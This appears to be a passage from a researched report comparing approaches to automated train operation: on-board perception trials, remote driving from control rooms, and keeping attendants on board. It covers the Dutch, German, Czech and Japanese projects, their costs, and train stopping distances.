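- Automatic driving would not resume after the stop at Kennispark. The driver moved the train a little way by hand and then handed it back.
- The collision avoidance system had faults in the early tests, and the driver had to step in as the train approached an obstacle.

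If a run ended anywhere other than the planned location, the system could not close it properly or switch to the other cab. Staff also had to enter the train's running number by hand after each automatic change of cab and test the brakes after uncoupling. The trial did not cover waking the train or preparing it for service.

Observers recorded the number of interventions on each run, but Braakman and colleagues give no total. The 49 completed runs also exclude those that staff drove manually because of technical or operational restrictions. The published figures are therefore not enough to calculate a success rate.

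Once the early faults were fixed, the collision avoidance system needed no further help from the driver. It stopped the train at least 15 metres from buffer stops and other trains. It also slowed for people standing safely behind the line on the platform, and on curves it sometimes mistook a train on the next track for an obstacle. These errors delayed the train but endangered nobody. The obstacle tests took place in daylight and good weather, at no more than 20 km/h.

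The team calculated that its sensors had enough range to stop the train from 34 km/h at most, but the train ran faster than that on the main line. The report gives the highest speed of the trial as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in another, and at either speed the train would have hit a person on the track before it could stop. A human driver often couldn't stop in time at those speeds either, but can see much further ahead and sound the horn. On the faster stretches, the trial showed that the train could follow its timetable and obey signals on a busy line, but not that the cameras could replace the safety driver in watching the track.

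One remedy the report suggests is to limit the train to about 30 km/h, which would be tolerable in a yard but would hold up other traffic on a busy main line. The other is to add detectors beside the track at curves and level crossings, but that would weaken one of the main arguments for on-board perception, that the line can stay as it is.

### Northeim to Bodenfelde: reading the signals

The ARTE project aimed to show that automatic driving does not require ETCS either. Alstom, DLR and the Technical University of Berlin converted a 20-year-old diesel train and ran it on a 36-kilometre single-track line in Lower Saxony with ten level crossings and a tunnel. A recognition system on the train read the lineside signals and converted them into a movement authority. Satellite navigation replaced the beacons that an ETCS train uses to determine its position, and other sensors took over in the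 tunnel.

The project added functions step by step during 2024. In October and December, the train completed the round trip at GoA3 with everything working, and sometimes switched to GoA4. It ran between the regular trains, usually two or three round trips a day, and the railway did not have to close the line. A safety driver and a test manager stayed in the cab throughout. The project tested obstacle detection separately, using dummies on Alstom's fenced test track in Salzgitter, because safety rules prohibit placing obstacles on a public line in service.

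In the final phase the train approached signals about 110 times, and the system read every one correctly. It also handled a signal changing to a less restrictive indication during the approach. This is a good result for a prototype, but the sample is small. With no errors in 110 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 37, at 95 percent confidence. That limit could be higher because the calculation assumes 110 independent tests, and the train passed the same signals repeatedly.

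The required error rate is much lower, because misreading a signal can be worse than overlooking an obstacle. On an ETCS line, a perception error may cause the train to hit something on the track, but the movement authority still keeps it away from other trains. If the train gets its authority by reading signals, misreading a red signal as green could send it towards another train. During the trial, Germany's older train protection system, PZB, kept running in the background as a safeguard for the safety driver. It was not connected to the automation, and the train had to drive more slowly than it would have under ETCS to avoid triggering the PZB brakes.

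ARTE also showed that a line needs a lot of preparation even when it is supposedly left unchanged. The team had to record the signals and other features on site and enter them in a digital map. It ruled out several other lines because planned new signalling would have made the data obsolete. The map of the chosen line still lacked some routes through the stations, and the safety driver took over when a signaller sent the train onto an unmapped track. The Dutch team had similar trouble with maintenance work. With on-board intelligence, the railway does not have to build fences and detectors, but someone has to keep the map accurate for as long as the trains run.

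### EDITA and the Mireo

EDITA, the pilot train at Kopidlno, is a test of Europe's Rail's design. AŽD, a Czech signalling company, developed the train and provides the 24-kilometre test line. The company reports that EDITA covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers between April and early October 2025. The train runs at GoA3 under ETCS Level 2. According to RAILTARGET, a driver stays on board to monitor safety and intervene if necessary, in line with current law.

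This is the closest any of the four has come to ordinary service. Passenger trains have to deal with boarding, doors and stations on every trip, which an empty train on its way to a siding largely avoids. The distance alone is weak evidence of safety without a record of how often the driver had to act. AŽD's planned improvements for the following year included a lidar with a wider field of view, chiefly for curves, and a request stop that would relay a waiting passenger's signal to the train.

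EDITA also tests whether railways can combine parts from competing suppliers. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) lists components from AŽD, Alstom, Faiveley and Indra. The aim is to let railways swap one company's obstacle detector or positioning unit for another's without redesigning the train. AŽD's *Czech Republic at the Centre of European Rail Innovation* reports a successful demonstration at the project's final event in June 2026. Interchangeable parts would make these trains cheaper to buy and maintain, but a successful swap does not show whether the sensors are good enough.

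According to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026), the AutomatedTrain partners presented the Mireo, a Siemens regional train, on 8 September 2026 at a site in Berlin-Spandau. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* reports that, after a start command, the train prepares itself, runs its self-tests and travels from the depot to its first station. A safety computer named AVVO handles selected critical functions and puts the train into a safe state if something fails. The Mireo therefore automates the preparation that the Dutch trial left out, although people still have to do some checks, such as those on safety-relevant controls.

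Siemens says the project demonstrates that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible", and Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) reported a first fully automated run in an open rail system without a driver. The project's own trade-fair handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), describes more limited conditions, with a protected environment, a top speed of 40 km/h, track with ETCS and a safety driver on the train. The project also excluded level crossings from the start. A second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, did run on an open network, but its obstacle detection was in "shadow mode", which meant it recorded what it detected and had no control over the train. Both trains were useful, since one showed the complete chain from sensor to brake and the other gathered data in real surroundings, but no train in the project did both at once.

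### What the control room still does

All four projects keep a control room, or plan for one. In the Dutch trial, NS built one service to send the train its timetable, with live updates from the national traffic management system, and another to send its list of tasks. At a public demonstration in September 2025, unexpected changes to the timetable data interfered with the schedule. ARTE simulated the trackside part of the ATO on a computer in the train, which was enough for a test but would not coordinate a fleet. The Mireo leaves the depot and returns to it on commands from the operations centre.

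The control room also provides the fallback. A remote operator at NS's centre in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away, could stop the Sprinter, switch it to remote driving and continue the journey, even after the train had stopped itself because of a fault. ARTE tried remote driving from a tablet. For EDITA, AŽD is developing control from a workstation or tablet and is considering a permanent control post at a station or its head office, according to Railway Supply's *AZD Praha expands its driverless rail project*.

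On-board perception can only partly make up for a radio failure. A train with working sensors can still stop for a fallen tree, and one that reads lineside signals can keep going, but a train under ETCS Level 2 has to stop where its last movement authority ends. If the automation also breaks down while the radio is out, the remote operator can't help, and the train has to wait for someone to reach it unless a person on board can drive it.

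## Trains driven or rescued from a remote control room

In those four projects, the remote operator was there to back up the software. A railway can also leave out most of the software and have a driver do the whole job from a desk, using video.

Driving from a remote control room is attractive because little changes except the driver's location. A trained person still makes the judgements, so the railway doesn't have to prove that a computer can handle everything it might meet on an open line. It still has the narrower task of proving that the camera images are good enough to drive by and that the train will stop safely if the connection fails.

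Driving from a control room also saves drivers a lot of walking between trains. A driver who has just parked one train can start on the next within minutes, even if it is in another town. This would ease the driver shortage, which is likely to get worse. Schindler, Wink and colleagues (2025), in *Stufenweise Einführung von Remote Train Operation für Bereit- und Abstellungsfahrten*, cite an industry forecast that half of Germany's train operating staff will reach retirement age by 2030. They add that German depots generally have no plans for ETCS, so automation that depends on it will not reach them soon. Remote driving, by contrast, can start with the existing signals.

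### The connection between train and desk

NS also used the Sprinter from the Hengelo–Enschede trial for remote driving without ATO. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes four cameras at each end of the train. Two look ahead, one with a wide view and one zoomed in, and the others show the coupler and the pantograph, the arm that collects current from the overhead wire. On-board hardware compresses the pictures, and a 5G router sends them over a public mobile network to Utrecht. The link is encrypted and uses a private access point, so other users of the network have no route to the train.

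The desk is a modified Sprinter driving desk. Its screens show the video and the train's speed, brake pressure, alarms and position on a map. The lever, horn and other controls send commands to the train's control computer, which carries them out as if they had come from the cab. Train protection supervises the remote driver as it would a driver on board.

NS fitted no microphones because it expected video to be enough, so the remote drivers could hear the train's horn only through their video call with the crew. Schindler and colleagues include microphones from the start and synchronise the sound with the video.

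The control computer accepts a remote driver only if the control centre has proved its identity, the connection is healthy and nobody in the cab has control. The train then constantly checks for a sign-of-life signal from the desk. If none arrives for two seconds, or if the latency stays too high for that long, the train cancels all remote commands and applies the full service brake. It will not move again until a driver on board takes over with a key, or the link returns and the remote driver has set the lever to zero. Setting the lever to zero prevents an old command from suddenly setting the train in motion.

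Those two seconds matter much more at high speed. At 25 km/h, a normal speed in a yard, the train covers 14 metres before it starts to brake and about 36 metres in total before it stops, assuming the braking rate used earlier. At 125 km/h, the top speed on the Dutch line, it covers 69 metres before it starts to brake and more than 600 metres in total.

Braking automatically when the connection is lost makes a remotely driven train safer, but leaves it stationary on the line. When a music festival drew 17,500 visitors to a site near Enschede station, the mobile network became so busy that remote driving was impossible. A railway can reduce this risk by reserving capacity on the public network or by building its own network, though a private network is feasible in a depot but expensive along hundreds of kilometres of line.

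### Moving empty trains in depots

Depot trains are slow and empty, and staff are usually nearby if something breaks. Schindler and colleagues divide the work into three stages.

In the first, a remote driver takes over a train that is already powered up and moves it around the depot. Most controls in a modern cab turn the driver's action into an electrical signal, which added equipment can imitate while the controls still work normally for a driver on board. The emergency brake and emergency stop button may need a separate mechanism.

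The second stage adds preparation and shutdown. The remote driver has to enter train data and test the safety systems, either through a connection to the train's control computer or with a robot arm that works the controls. This stage still excludes trains that staff have switched off completely.

In the third stage, the remote driver takes the train onto the public network and into the station. Speeds are higher there, the driver has more kinds of signal to read, and people are standing on the platforms. Staff often switch train protection off inside a depot, so the remote driver must be able to turn it back on and test it. This requires direct access to the train's control computer, and the authorities may have to approve at least part of the modified vehicle again.

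On 29 January 2026, Deutsche Bahn and Alstom demonstrated the first of these stages with a remotely driven S-Bahn train at the Steinhausen depot in Munich, where staff make about 350 shunting movements a day. According to Railway Gazette, Deutsche Bahn spent €1 million on equipping the train and building the operator's desk. The operator can use the depot's private 5G network to drive the train, close its doors, switch on its lights and sound its horn.

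The train belongs to class 423, an older type with about 400 units in Germany. Alstom (2026) describes a gateway that translates the train's existing control system into a standard interface, so the same desk could work with other types. This could affect costs more than the driving itself, because a depot that needed a different desk for every class would lose much of the flexibility it was paying for. A rollout in Munich could begin in 2028, subject to approval and funding.

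RemODtrAIn, a larger German project, combines remote driving with obstacle detection that uses AI "as a support system" for the remote driver, according to DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch*. Siemens Mobility leads the 12 partners, which include several Deutsche Bahn companies, DLR, three technical universities and MIRA, a subsidiary of the defence and automotive group Rheinmetall. The project has €17 million in public funding.

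The partners plan to control an ICE 4, a long-distance high-speed train, from a control centre at the Cologne-Nippes depot. DLR's *RemODtrAIn* lists this as the first validation site, followed by a 5G test area at Annaberg-Buchholz in Saxony with a regional diesel train. Obstacle detection will be tested separately on the Berlin S-Bahn. Unlike the Munich trial, the project has to cope with the varying quality of a public 5G network. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection* (2025) announced the project in December 2025, and tests on the trains are not due until 2028, so there are no results yet on how well remote control and obstacle detection work together.

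Combining a human operator with AI obstacle detection is promising because it relies less on the AI, which AutomatedTrain kept out of its safety functions altogether. As long as the operator keeps watching the track, a missed detection leaves them no worse off than having no detector. But an operator who comes to rely on the warnings may stop watching, and then the detector needs to be nearly as good as one that works alone.

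### Rescuing a train that has stopped

A remote driver rescuing an automated train can use much the same equipment as one moving trains around a depot. But the rescuer takes over in the middle of a problem and has to work out what has happened before moving the train, whereas the depot driver already knows where the train is and what it is about to do.

In the examples given in *Neue Arbeitsplätze im automatisierten Bahnverkehr* (Naumann, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), much of the remote driver's work is diagnosis. If the barriers at a level crossing have failed, the remote driver takes the train across on a formal order. After a collision with an object, the remote driver must first examine the surroundings and the state of the train, then either continue slowly enough to stop within the visible distance or arrange for recovery. A technical fault may lead to an evacuation and replacement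 transport. Quante (2026) adds that remote drivers also supervise the automated trains between incidents.

The German ATO-Cargo project splits supervision and remote driving between two people. A supervisor watches the fleet from one desk and, when an alarm comes in, hands the affected train to a remote driver at another. The supervisor can then keep watching the other trains, but the remote driver starts out knowing less about what led up to the alarm.

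ARTE took a simpler approach, using a tablet that could be operated by a remote operator or by an attendant with extra training in railway operations. Naumann and colleagues found the tablet practical, particularly with someone on board, although users wanted better video and smoother control. Driving from a distant control centre was the hardest variant tested.

Rescue also requires good network coverage along the whole route, not just in the depot, because an automated train can break down anywhere on it.

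The Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail has begun a one-year trial of automated freight trains on the Betuweroute, the freight line from Rotterdam towards Germany. According to Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*, the trial uses a DB Cargo locomotive with wagons of varying weights but no commercial cargo. The trial covers GoA2 and GoA4, and the locomotive carries equipment for remote monitoring and control.

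### Driving passengers in normal service

Continuous remote driving of passenger trains is much further off. The Munich and Dutch tests and RemODtrAIn all concern empty trains. The remote driver of a passenger train also has to control the doors safely and talk to passengers, particularly in an emergency. The Dutch desk could not operate the doors.

The driver would also have to concentrate on screens for much longer. An average Dutch run took 12 minutes, and Braakman and colleagues call for research into alertness before anyone drives remotely for more than 10 minutes.

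### Where to begin

R2DATO, the European project behind the Dutch trials, has also considered how railways could introduce remote driving. Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, also known as D12.1, set out an order based on where the train is and what it is doing:

1. Parked trains in a depot, which the operator can wake up and check.
2. Trains moving within the depot.
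3. Empty trains running from the depot to their first platform.
4. Empty passenger trains and freight trains on the main line.
5. Main-line trains with passengers.

Each step adds to the functions of the previous ones. Parked trains come first because a depot is a controlled environment and a stationary train can do little harm. Passengers come last because they bring the most complexity and risk.

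For a passenger operator that wants to save money, the same document recommends starting instead with driving an empty train from A to B, while local staff still prepare and couple it. Remote preparation comes second and remote coupling third. Ordering the stages by risk puts the parked train first, but starting up a train remotely saves little if a driver still has to travel to the yard to move it. The first three stages by location are therefore better read as a way to limit risk, and the A-to-B plan as the smallest package worth buying.

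Both approaches begin with depot work, partly because some problems need someone on site to fix them. When a coupling had a mechanical fault during the Dutch tests, the safety driver had to fix it on the spot. In a yard, another member of staff could do that.

Remote operation has advanced faster in tram depots. In tests at the Holtet depot in Oslo, a remote operator started up, prepared and drove a tram. The next step is for trams to carry out whole depot tasks automatically while a person supervises. Funke and colleagues expect this to happen sooner for trams than for trains, whose shunting often extends onto the main line and may require ETCS in stations and yards.

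Funke and colleagues treat remote driving of freight trains mainly as a fallback for GoA4. Freight therefore needs its own plan, since a railway cannot introduce remote driving first and add automation later. Both have to be ready together, because without remote driving a failed train with nobody on board would block the line.

Freight trains are also harder to drive, and a remote driver has to control them without feeling them move. The brakes on a passenger multiple unit respond quickly and fairly evenly, but a freight train's rear wagons brake later than its front ones because the brake command travels as a change of air pressure along a pipe that can be several hundred metres long. A sudden change in power can push the wagons together or pull them apart, and the usual European screw coupling has a force limit of about 450 kilonewtons. The liquid in a tank wagon can also surge.

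Some European freight locomotives are more than 40 years old, and many lack a suitable electronic connection to the brakes or power controls. A remote driver who only has to bring a failed train to the next depot can drive slowly, so the forces are easier to manage than they are for the automation that normally drives the train at full speed.

### Calls that someone must answer

Funke and colleagues require reliable voice communication before the driver is taken off any train. Someone who can act must answer when a signaller calls a train or sends an emergency alert to all trains in an area, for example because of an obstruction that none of their drivers can see yet.

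The existing railway radio system, GSM-R, routes emergency calls and calls to signallers by location. Schindler and colleagues explain that the train and the remote desk must be in the same radio cell for these calls to reach the right place. A remote driver in Utrecht would not automatically receive an alert for trains around Hengelo. In the Dutch trial, calls did not go through to the desk, which was one reason a driver had to stay on the train.

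Automatic braking does not solve this problem, because it reacts when the data link fails, and the link may be working while the remote driver continues towards a danger the signaller has just announced. D12.1 therefore requires signallers to be able to call and send alerts in the usual way, and developers to check any new connection for delay and sound quality. Having the desk on site at the depot can avoid much of the difficulty, but this is not possible when one desk serves several distant yards. Schindler and colleagues say the solution still needs research.

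### Does one driver per train save anything?

Railways want remote operation to use drivers more efficiently, according to heise online's *Remote Train Operation* (2026), based on interviews with Alstom and ProRail about projects for Munich and the Netherlands. But a remotely driven train still needs one driver. The railway must also pay for cameras, data links and desks, and as long as a safety driver stays on board, it needs more staff than before. Funke and colleagues accept that the Dutch arrangement was not commercially viable for this reason.

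The reply is that depot drivers spend much of their shift not driving. If *d* is the driving time for one movement, *w* the time spent walking and waiting, and *h* the time needed to take over a train at a desk, a remote driver can handle

(*w* + *d*) / (*h* + *d*)

times as many movements. Suppose a movement takes 12 minutes, with 20 minutes of walking and waiting beforehand, and a remote takeover needs 3 minutes. The driver can then do about twice as much. On a three-hour passenger journey with the same 20 and 3 minutes, the gain is only 9 percent.

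These times are illustrative, but they show why the objection is much weaker for depots than for passenger services. Remote driving also saves time on preparation, because a driver on board has to wait while the train starts up and tests itself, whereas a remote driver can start several trains and check each one when it is ready. At Steinhausen, saving ten minutes on each of the 350 daily movements would free about 58 hours of working time a day. Deutsche Bahn would have to equip most of the trains to achieve that, and would still need people on site for couplings and faults.

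Suppliers sometimes claim more. Higgins (2026), in *Rheinmetall and Siemens advance secure remote train operation*, reports that a single operator can "control multiple vehicles or switch between vehicle types as needed". The depot saving comes from switching from one train to the next, but D12.1 describes driving several at once as "probably not going to happen".

Remote driving will not produce new drivers by itself, since it draws on the same qualified staff, but it may keep some of them at work for longer. Several participants in the Dutch trial came from an NS department for drivers who are temporarily unable to do their normal job. In a German online survey of 100 people, about a third said they would be very likely to retrain as remote drivers. One idea for making the job more attractive was to alternate between the desk and the cab.

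When remote drivers only rescue trains that otherwise drive themselves, a few of them can serve a large fleet, as long as breakdowns are rare and happen separately. If a storm or a software fault stopped ten trains at once, the control room would need ten remote drivers, or some of the trains would have to wait.

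## Keeping a trained person on the train

A train with a trained person on board does not have to wait for a free remote driver. That person can smell smoke, tell passengers what is happening, lead them off the train and look at a door that won't close. Some attendants can also drive the train to the next station. Supporters of this arrangement generally accept automatic driving for routine operation but want someone on board to deal with anything else.

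London's Docklands Light Railway needed trained staff on its trains on the morning of 10 March 2009. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010), major signalling failures began with the first trains at 5:30, and for an hour staff drove every train in service by hand. Only 6 of the usual 30 trains were running, but they could keep moving without waiting for someone to reach them, because staff were already on board.

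### The last few percent

In a paper for ERA, Brandenburger argues on economic grounds for keeping people involved. The last part of an everyday task often takes the most effort, so a sensible person may stop at 95 percent or ask for help. Brandenburger thinks railways should likewise leave some situations to people, because automating every possible one would be "overly costly at a minimum".

Brandenburger adds three reasons. Conditions on a main line change so much that someone has to keep reassessing them and replanning. The law currently requires human supervision. The public also demands high safety, but automation only makes economic sense if it is allowed to make some errors, so people have to watch for them.

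The last few percent plausibly cost the most, because rare problems have little in common. In the Dutch trial, for example, wrong timetable data and a lost position need different technical solutions. But Brandenburger gives no cost figures for solving such problems or for staffing the trains instead. A person on every train costs money every day, whereas a railway can copy finished software to its whole fleet. The argument for keeping a trained person on board is therefore stronger for a rural line with a handful of trains than for a large metro.

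Parts of the argument are also nearly circular. The legal requirement explains why railways keep people today, but it doesn't show that they should, and Brandenburger accepts that the rules may be open to negotiation once there is conclusive proof of safety. The paper also treats current projects that combine automation with human work as a sign that people have a central role. Several of those projects were set up to put this idea into practice, so their existence can't confirm it.

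The person Brandenburger has in mind works remotely, so the argument supports staff on board only if some of the remaining problems need someone at the train. Some clearly do, since a remote operator can talk to sports fans who are forcing a door open but can't stand in front of it.

In early experiments that Brandenburger cites, operators had a more even workload and less fatigue at GoA3 and GoA4 than when monitoring from the cab at GoA2. Another study found that people expected more job satisfaction at GoA3. The researchers had no comparable measure of how well people perform at GoA3. This limited evidence favours giving attendants other work on the train over seating them at the front to watch.

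### Docklands: an attendant who can drive

KeolisAmey (2025) operates the Docklands railway with an attendant on every train and more than 50 trains in service at peak times. The attendant looks after passengers, checks tickets and closes the doors. The train then leaves by itself.

The attendant can drive the train from controls at the front. When automatic train protection (ATP) is working, the train brakes automatically if the attendant goes too fast or tries to leave before the system has set a route. If the signalling fails completely, the attendant can drive at up to 20 km/h with limited protection, but only when a controller instructs them to and authorises the movement.

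Even an attendant who can drive does not decide alone whether the train may move. The controller can see where the other trains are and the attendant can see the track ahead, and they have to tell each other what they see by voice. If they can't reach each other, the attendant can still help passengers but has no authority to drive in this emergency mode.

Training for the emergency mode is difficult because attendants seldom use it. After a train derailed later that March morning with an attendant at the controls, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the training material did not match the written procedure, and that the operator had not adequately taught or tested how to drive over points in this mode. Attendants get more practice at ordinary driving. In FitzGerald's *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator* (2019), the attendant Mike Warwicker describes driving trains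 to and from the depot and when they break down.

### JR Kyushu: a stop button but no driving controls

Japan has added a grade, "GoA2.5", that is not in the international standard. An attendant without a driving licence sits at the front, ready to stop the train. The railway company JR Kyushu has run the Kashii Line in Fukuoka this way since 16 March 2024. It is an open line with 25.4 kilometres of single track, 16 stations and 47 level crossings, according to *第２回地域鉄道における運転士確保に向けた緊急連絡会議における意見交換内容（概要）*, the Japanese transport ministry's summary of a meeting on driver recruitment. While the train is moving, the attendant keeps one hand on the emergency stop button and the other on a grip.

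MLIT's expert panel set out the attendant's role in *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会 とりまとめ* (2022). Its main principle is that attendants may do only work where a mistake cannot cause an accident such as a collision between trains. The panel divides the decisions roughly as follows, though details vary with the line and its equipment.

| Situation | What the attendant does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a station | Checks that it is safe, closes the doors, presses the start button | Attendant, within limits the system enforces |
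| Person or object on the track | Makes an emergency stop, sounds the horn if necessary | Attendant |
| Train has stopped in a tunnel or on a bridge | Enters a command for the ATO to move it to a safer place | Control room |
| Evacuation | Leads passengers off the train | Control room, or the attendant if the control room is out of reach |
| Automatic driving has failed | Waits for a driver or mechanic, or helps passengers leave | Control room |

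The Kashii Line's existing train protection receives signal information only when the train passes a beacon, so it cannot fully supervise a train setting off. *Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN* (Hiraguri and Fujita, 2022) describes how engineers addressed this with extra beacons and a fail-safe automatic train operation (ATO) system that checks the train's speed from a standstill. An attendant who misreads a signal and presses the start button should therefore not be able to send the train past it.

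Keeping the old equipment also saves money. Similar beacon-based systems make up more than 90 percent of Japan's train protection, and replacing them with continuous supervision would need a huge investment. The engineers tuned the new system during test runs covering 2,500 kilometres and 1,000 station stops before putting it into passenger service with a licensed driver on board.

A driver who sees someone close to the track can slow down as a precaution and watch, but the attendant has only a horn and an emergency stop button. MLIT warns that this may delay trains and that attendants may hesitate to press the button, so it wants them trained thoroughly. Other suggested training topics include doors, evacuation, unusual noises and a backup brake. Each company decides on its own course, and the panel sets no minimum hours. Attendants who watch the track generally need the same physical fitness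 as drivers, including good eyesight.

The attendant also cannot drive a train whose automation has failed. Passengers on the Kashii Line may have to wait for a driver, as they would on an unstaffed train, though they have an attendant with them who can help. This makes GoA2.5 a weaker fallback than the Docklands arrangement.

JR Kyushu plans to extend the system to parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines by late 2027, at a cost of about ¥3 billion, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*. Tokyo Metro is working on GoA2.5 for the Marunouchi Line, a busy underground line, as reported in Railway Gazette International's *Tokyo Metro to introduce GoA2·5 automated operation on the Marunouchi Line*.

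### JR East and ARTE: an attendant among the passengers

JR East, which runs high-speed Shinkansen trains from Tokyo, wants to take its crew away from the front altogether. JR East (2024) has announced these stages for the Joetsu Shinkansen:

1. In the 2028 financial year, trains start driving themselves on the 60.8 kilometres between Nagaoka and the Niigata depot, with a driver at the front (GoA2).
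2. In the 2029 financial year, empty trains start running without staff (GoA4) on the 5.1 kilometres between Niigata station and the depot.
3. By the mid-2030s, GoA2 reaches Tokyo. After that, passenger trains between Tokyo and Niigata move to GoA3, with crew who do not need to be at the front, and empty trains to GoA4.

JR East will therefore remove staff first from trains with no passengers to look after. From the second stage, it will also replace part of the driver's feel for the train with sensors on the bogies (the frames that hold the wheels), which will trigger an emergency stop if they detect abnormal shaking.

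The announcement does not cover what the GoA3 crew may decide or how JR East will train them. Under the definition MLIT uses, GoA3 staff do not handle emergency stops, and their main task when something goes wrong is to guide passengers to safety. A Shinkansen attendant with only those powers could not rescue a failed train.

The German ARTE project gives its attendant more to do. An "attendant-plus" normally looks after passengers, but if the automation fails, the attendant uses a tablet to drive the train, for example to the next station. The tablet needs a good mobile or Wi-Fi connection, unlike the controls that Docklands attendants use at the front of the train. The role requires extra railway training, but ARTE left the other details of the job to later research. For the trials on the public line, the project accepted only drivers and attendants with a current medical certificate, and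 trained them beforehand.

### Is the extra person worth the cost?

Replacing a driver with an attendant saves little if the two earn similar pay. Mattyblob, a member of a British rail forum, shared a 2020 job advert that offered Docklands attendants £45,000 a year for a 35-hour week. A train that runs 18 hours a day, every day, needs 126 hours of attendants' time a week, or 3.6 people. At that salary, they would cost about £160,000 a year before holidays, training and the employer's other costs. Attendants for 50 such trains would cost about £8 million a year.

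The usual argument for paying staff to stay on a driverless train is that they can do other work. JR East says that driverless operation will let trains run more flexibly and "free train crew to perform other important tasks". Nuremberg's service staff, for example, dealt with stuck doors. Attendants who check tickets also bring in revenue that covers part of their cost.

How much of this work attendants should do is disputed. RMT, a British transport union with members among the Docklands attendants, has objected to a target of 600 ticket scans a week for attendants on ticket-checking duty, or about 17 an hour over a 35-hour week. According to RMT London Calling's *Docklands Light Railway*, the operator imposed the target without consultation and did not confirm that attendants who miss it will avoid disciplinary action. RMT's complaint concerns working conditions, not whether trains need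 drivers, but a higher scan target also leaves attendants less time to notice that something is wrong.

The drivers whom Hunter and colleagues interviewed through ASLEF were cautious about automation itself, but they spoke for themselves and not for the union.

Finding staff is a harder problem than paying them, and keeping a person on every train does not reduce the number of people a railway needs. In February 2025, 79 of the 172 railways surveyed by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) did not have enough drivers for their current timetables, although 63 had some to spare. The ministry lists nine timetable changes since June 2024, including cuts and cancellations, which it attributes to driver shortages and similar causes.

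Using attendants instead of drivers widens the choice of staff. JR Kyushu introduced GoA2.5 partly because it expected trouble recruiting drivers, as Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line* reports, and its attendants need no licence. The physical requirements still rule out some candidates. A missing attendant can also stop a service, just as a missing driver can, because the ministry's panel wants trains to start only once the attendant is certain to be on board, and suggests using the start button to ensure this. The precaution makes sense because a Docklands train once left its attendant behind after she closed the doors from the platform, as The Register's *Docklands train runs off without operator* (2007) describes.

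GoA2.5 is practical for a rural railway that has enough station staff but too few drivers. A railway that can't fill any of its posts would have to run some trains with nobody on board.

### An attendant who cannot see the track

An attendant in the carriage can't see a fallen tree ahead. This matters less on the Docklands railway because the line is closed off and controllers can send attendants to the front when they expect trouble. One morning in March 2009, they ordered an attendant to stay there until further notice. On an open line, a tree may come into view long before an attendant can walk to the front.

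Supporters can reply that sensors on a GoA3 train monitor the track and that the attendant's work begins after the train has stopped. This division of labour is sensible, but the attendant does not make up for weak sensors, so the perception system has to be as good as on a train with nobody on board.

The view of the line matters again when the attendant takes over the driving. In summer 2024, ten drivers and attendants each used ARTE's tablet to drive a train over 7 to 8 kilometres of public line, aiming to hold 40 km/h and stop accurately at a platform. They drove from the cab and the passenger compartment. Across ARTE's tests, mental effort was highest and awareness of the situation lowest when people relied on video alone. A railway could therefore require the attendant to walk to the cab before driving. This might take several minutes on a crowded train, but the train would already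 be stopped.

Seating the attendant at the front, as JR Kyushu does, lets them see the track ahead but takes them away from the passengers. It may also prevent fewer collisions than one would expect. According to MLIT, even a driver who brakes on seeing an obstacle will find it hard to avoid.

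## Can sensors replace the driver's eyes?

Whether a person or a sensor detects an obstacle, the train can avoid a collision only if it still has room to stop. The stopping distance, as given earlier, is *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At Hengelo, the engineers used a reaction time of one second and braking at 1.1 metres per second squared, which suit a modern electric train on dry rails. A more cautious calculation, with two seconds and 0.7 metres per second squared, gives about 66 metres from 30 km/h, 110 metres from 40 km/h and 1,500 metres from 160 km/h. Freight trains need more distance at the same speed. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a summary from the EU's research information service, gives about 700 metres for a 2,000-tonne freight train at 80 km/h, where the cautious values give only 400.

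If someone steps onto the track 300 metres ahead of a train travelling at 160 km/h, a driver who brakes two seconds later will hit them at almost 150 km/h. A computer that brakes instantly will still hit them at about 140 km/h. At line speed, neither a driver nor a sensor can usually prevent a collision with something that comes into view late.

### What late braking still achieves

Late braking can still reduce the harm. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, works through the case of a train at 130 km/h approaching a car stranded on the track. Tagiew, a researcher at Germany's Federal Railway Authority, assumes braking at 1 metre per second squared with no delay. The horn sounds as braking begins, and the car's driver can hear it from 350 metres. On these assumptions, the results are as follows:

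| Train detects the car at | Speed on reaching the car | Warning time for the car's driver |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 114 km/h | 4 seconds |
| 350 m | 88 km/h | 12 seconds |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 seconds |
| 600 m | 37 km/h | 18 seconds |
| More than 652 m | Train stops in time | – |

A German standard assumes that a train hitting a car at more than 40 km/h kills the car's driver. Detecting the car at 600 metres instead of 500 gives the train more room to slow down, which could save a driver who stays in the car. Even detection at 350 metres gives most people time to get out.

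Tagiew estimates from 2021 EU statistics that collisions with people on foot cause roughly 70 percent of deaths in railway accidents, and collisions with cars 24 percent. Someone on foot who hears the horn may need only a second or two to step clear, so the horn can prevent a collision even when the distance is too short for the train to stop.

Braking after a collision still lowers the risk of derailment. A driver hears or feels the impact, but a driverless train needs a detector to register it. Tagiew found little research on impact detectors for main lines.

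### How far ahead drivers detect obstacles

Published measurements of drivers' eyesight are scarce. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) collected what they could find from three countries. In German field experiments, the median detection distance by day was 240 metres for a person, 300 metres for a car and 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket. At night, all three medians were below 60 metres. In Russian experiments in very clear weather, the average detection distance was 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one.

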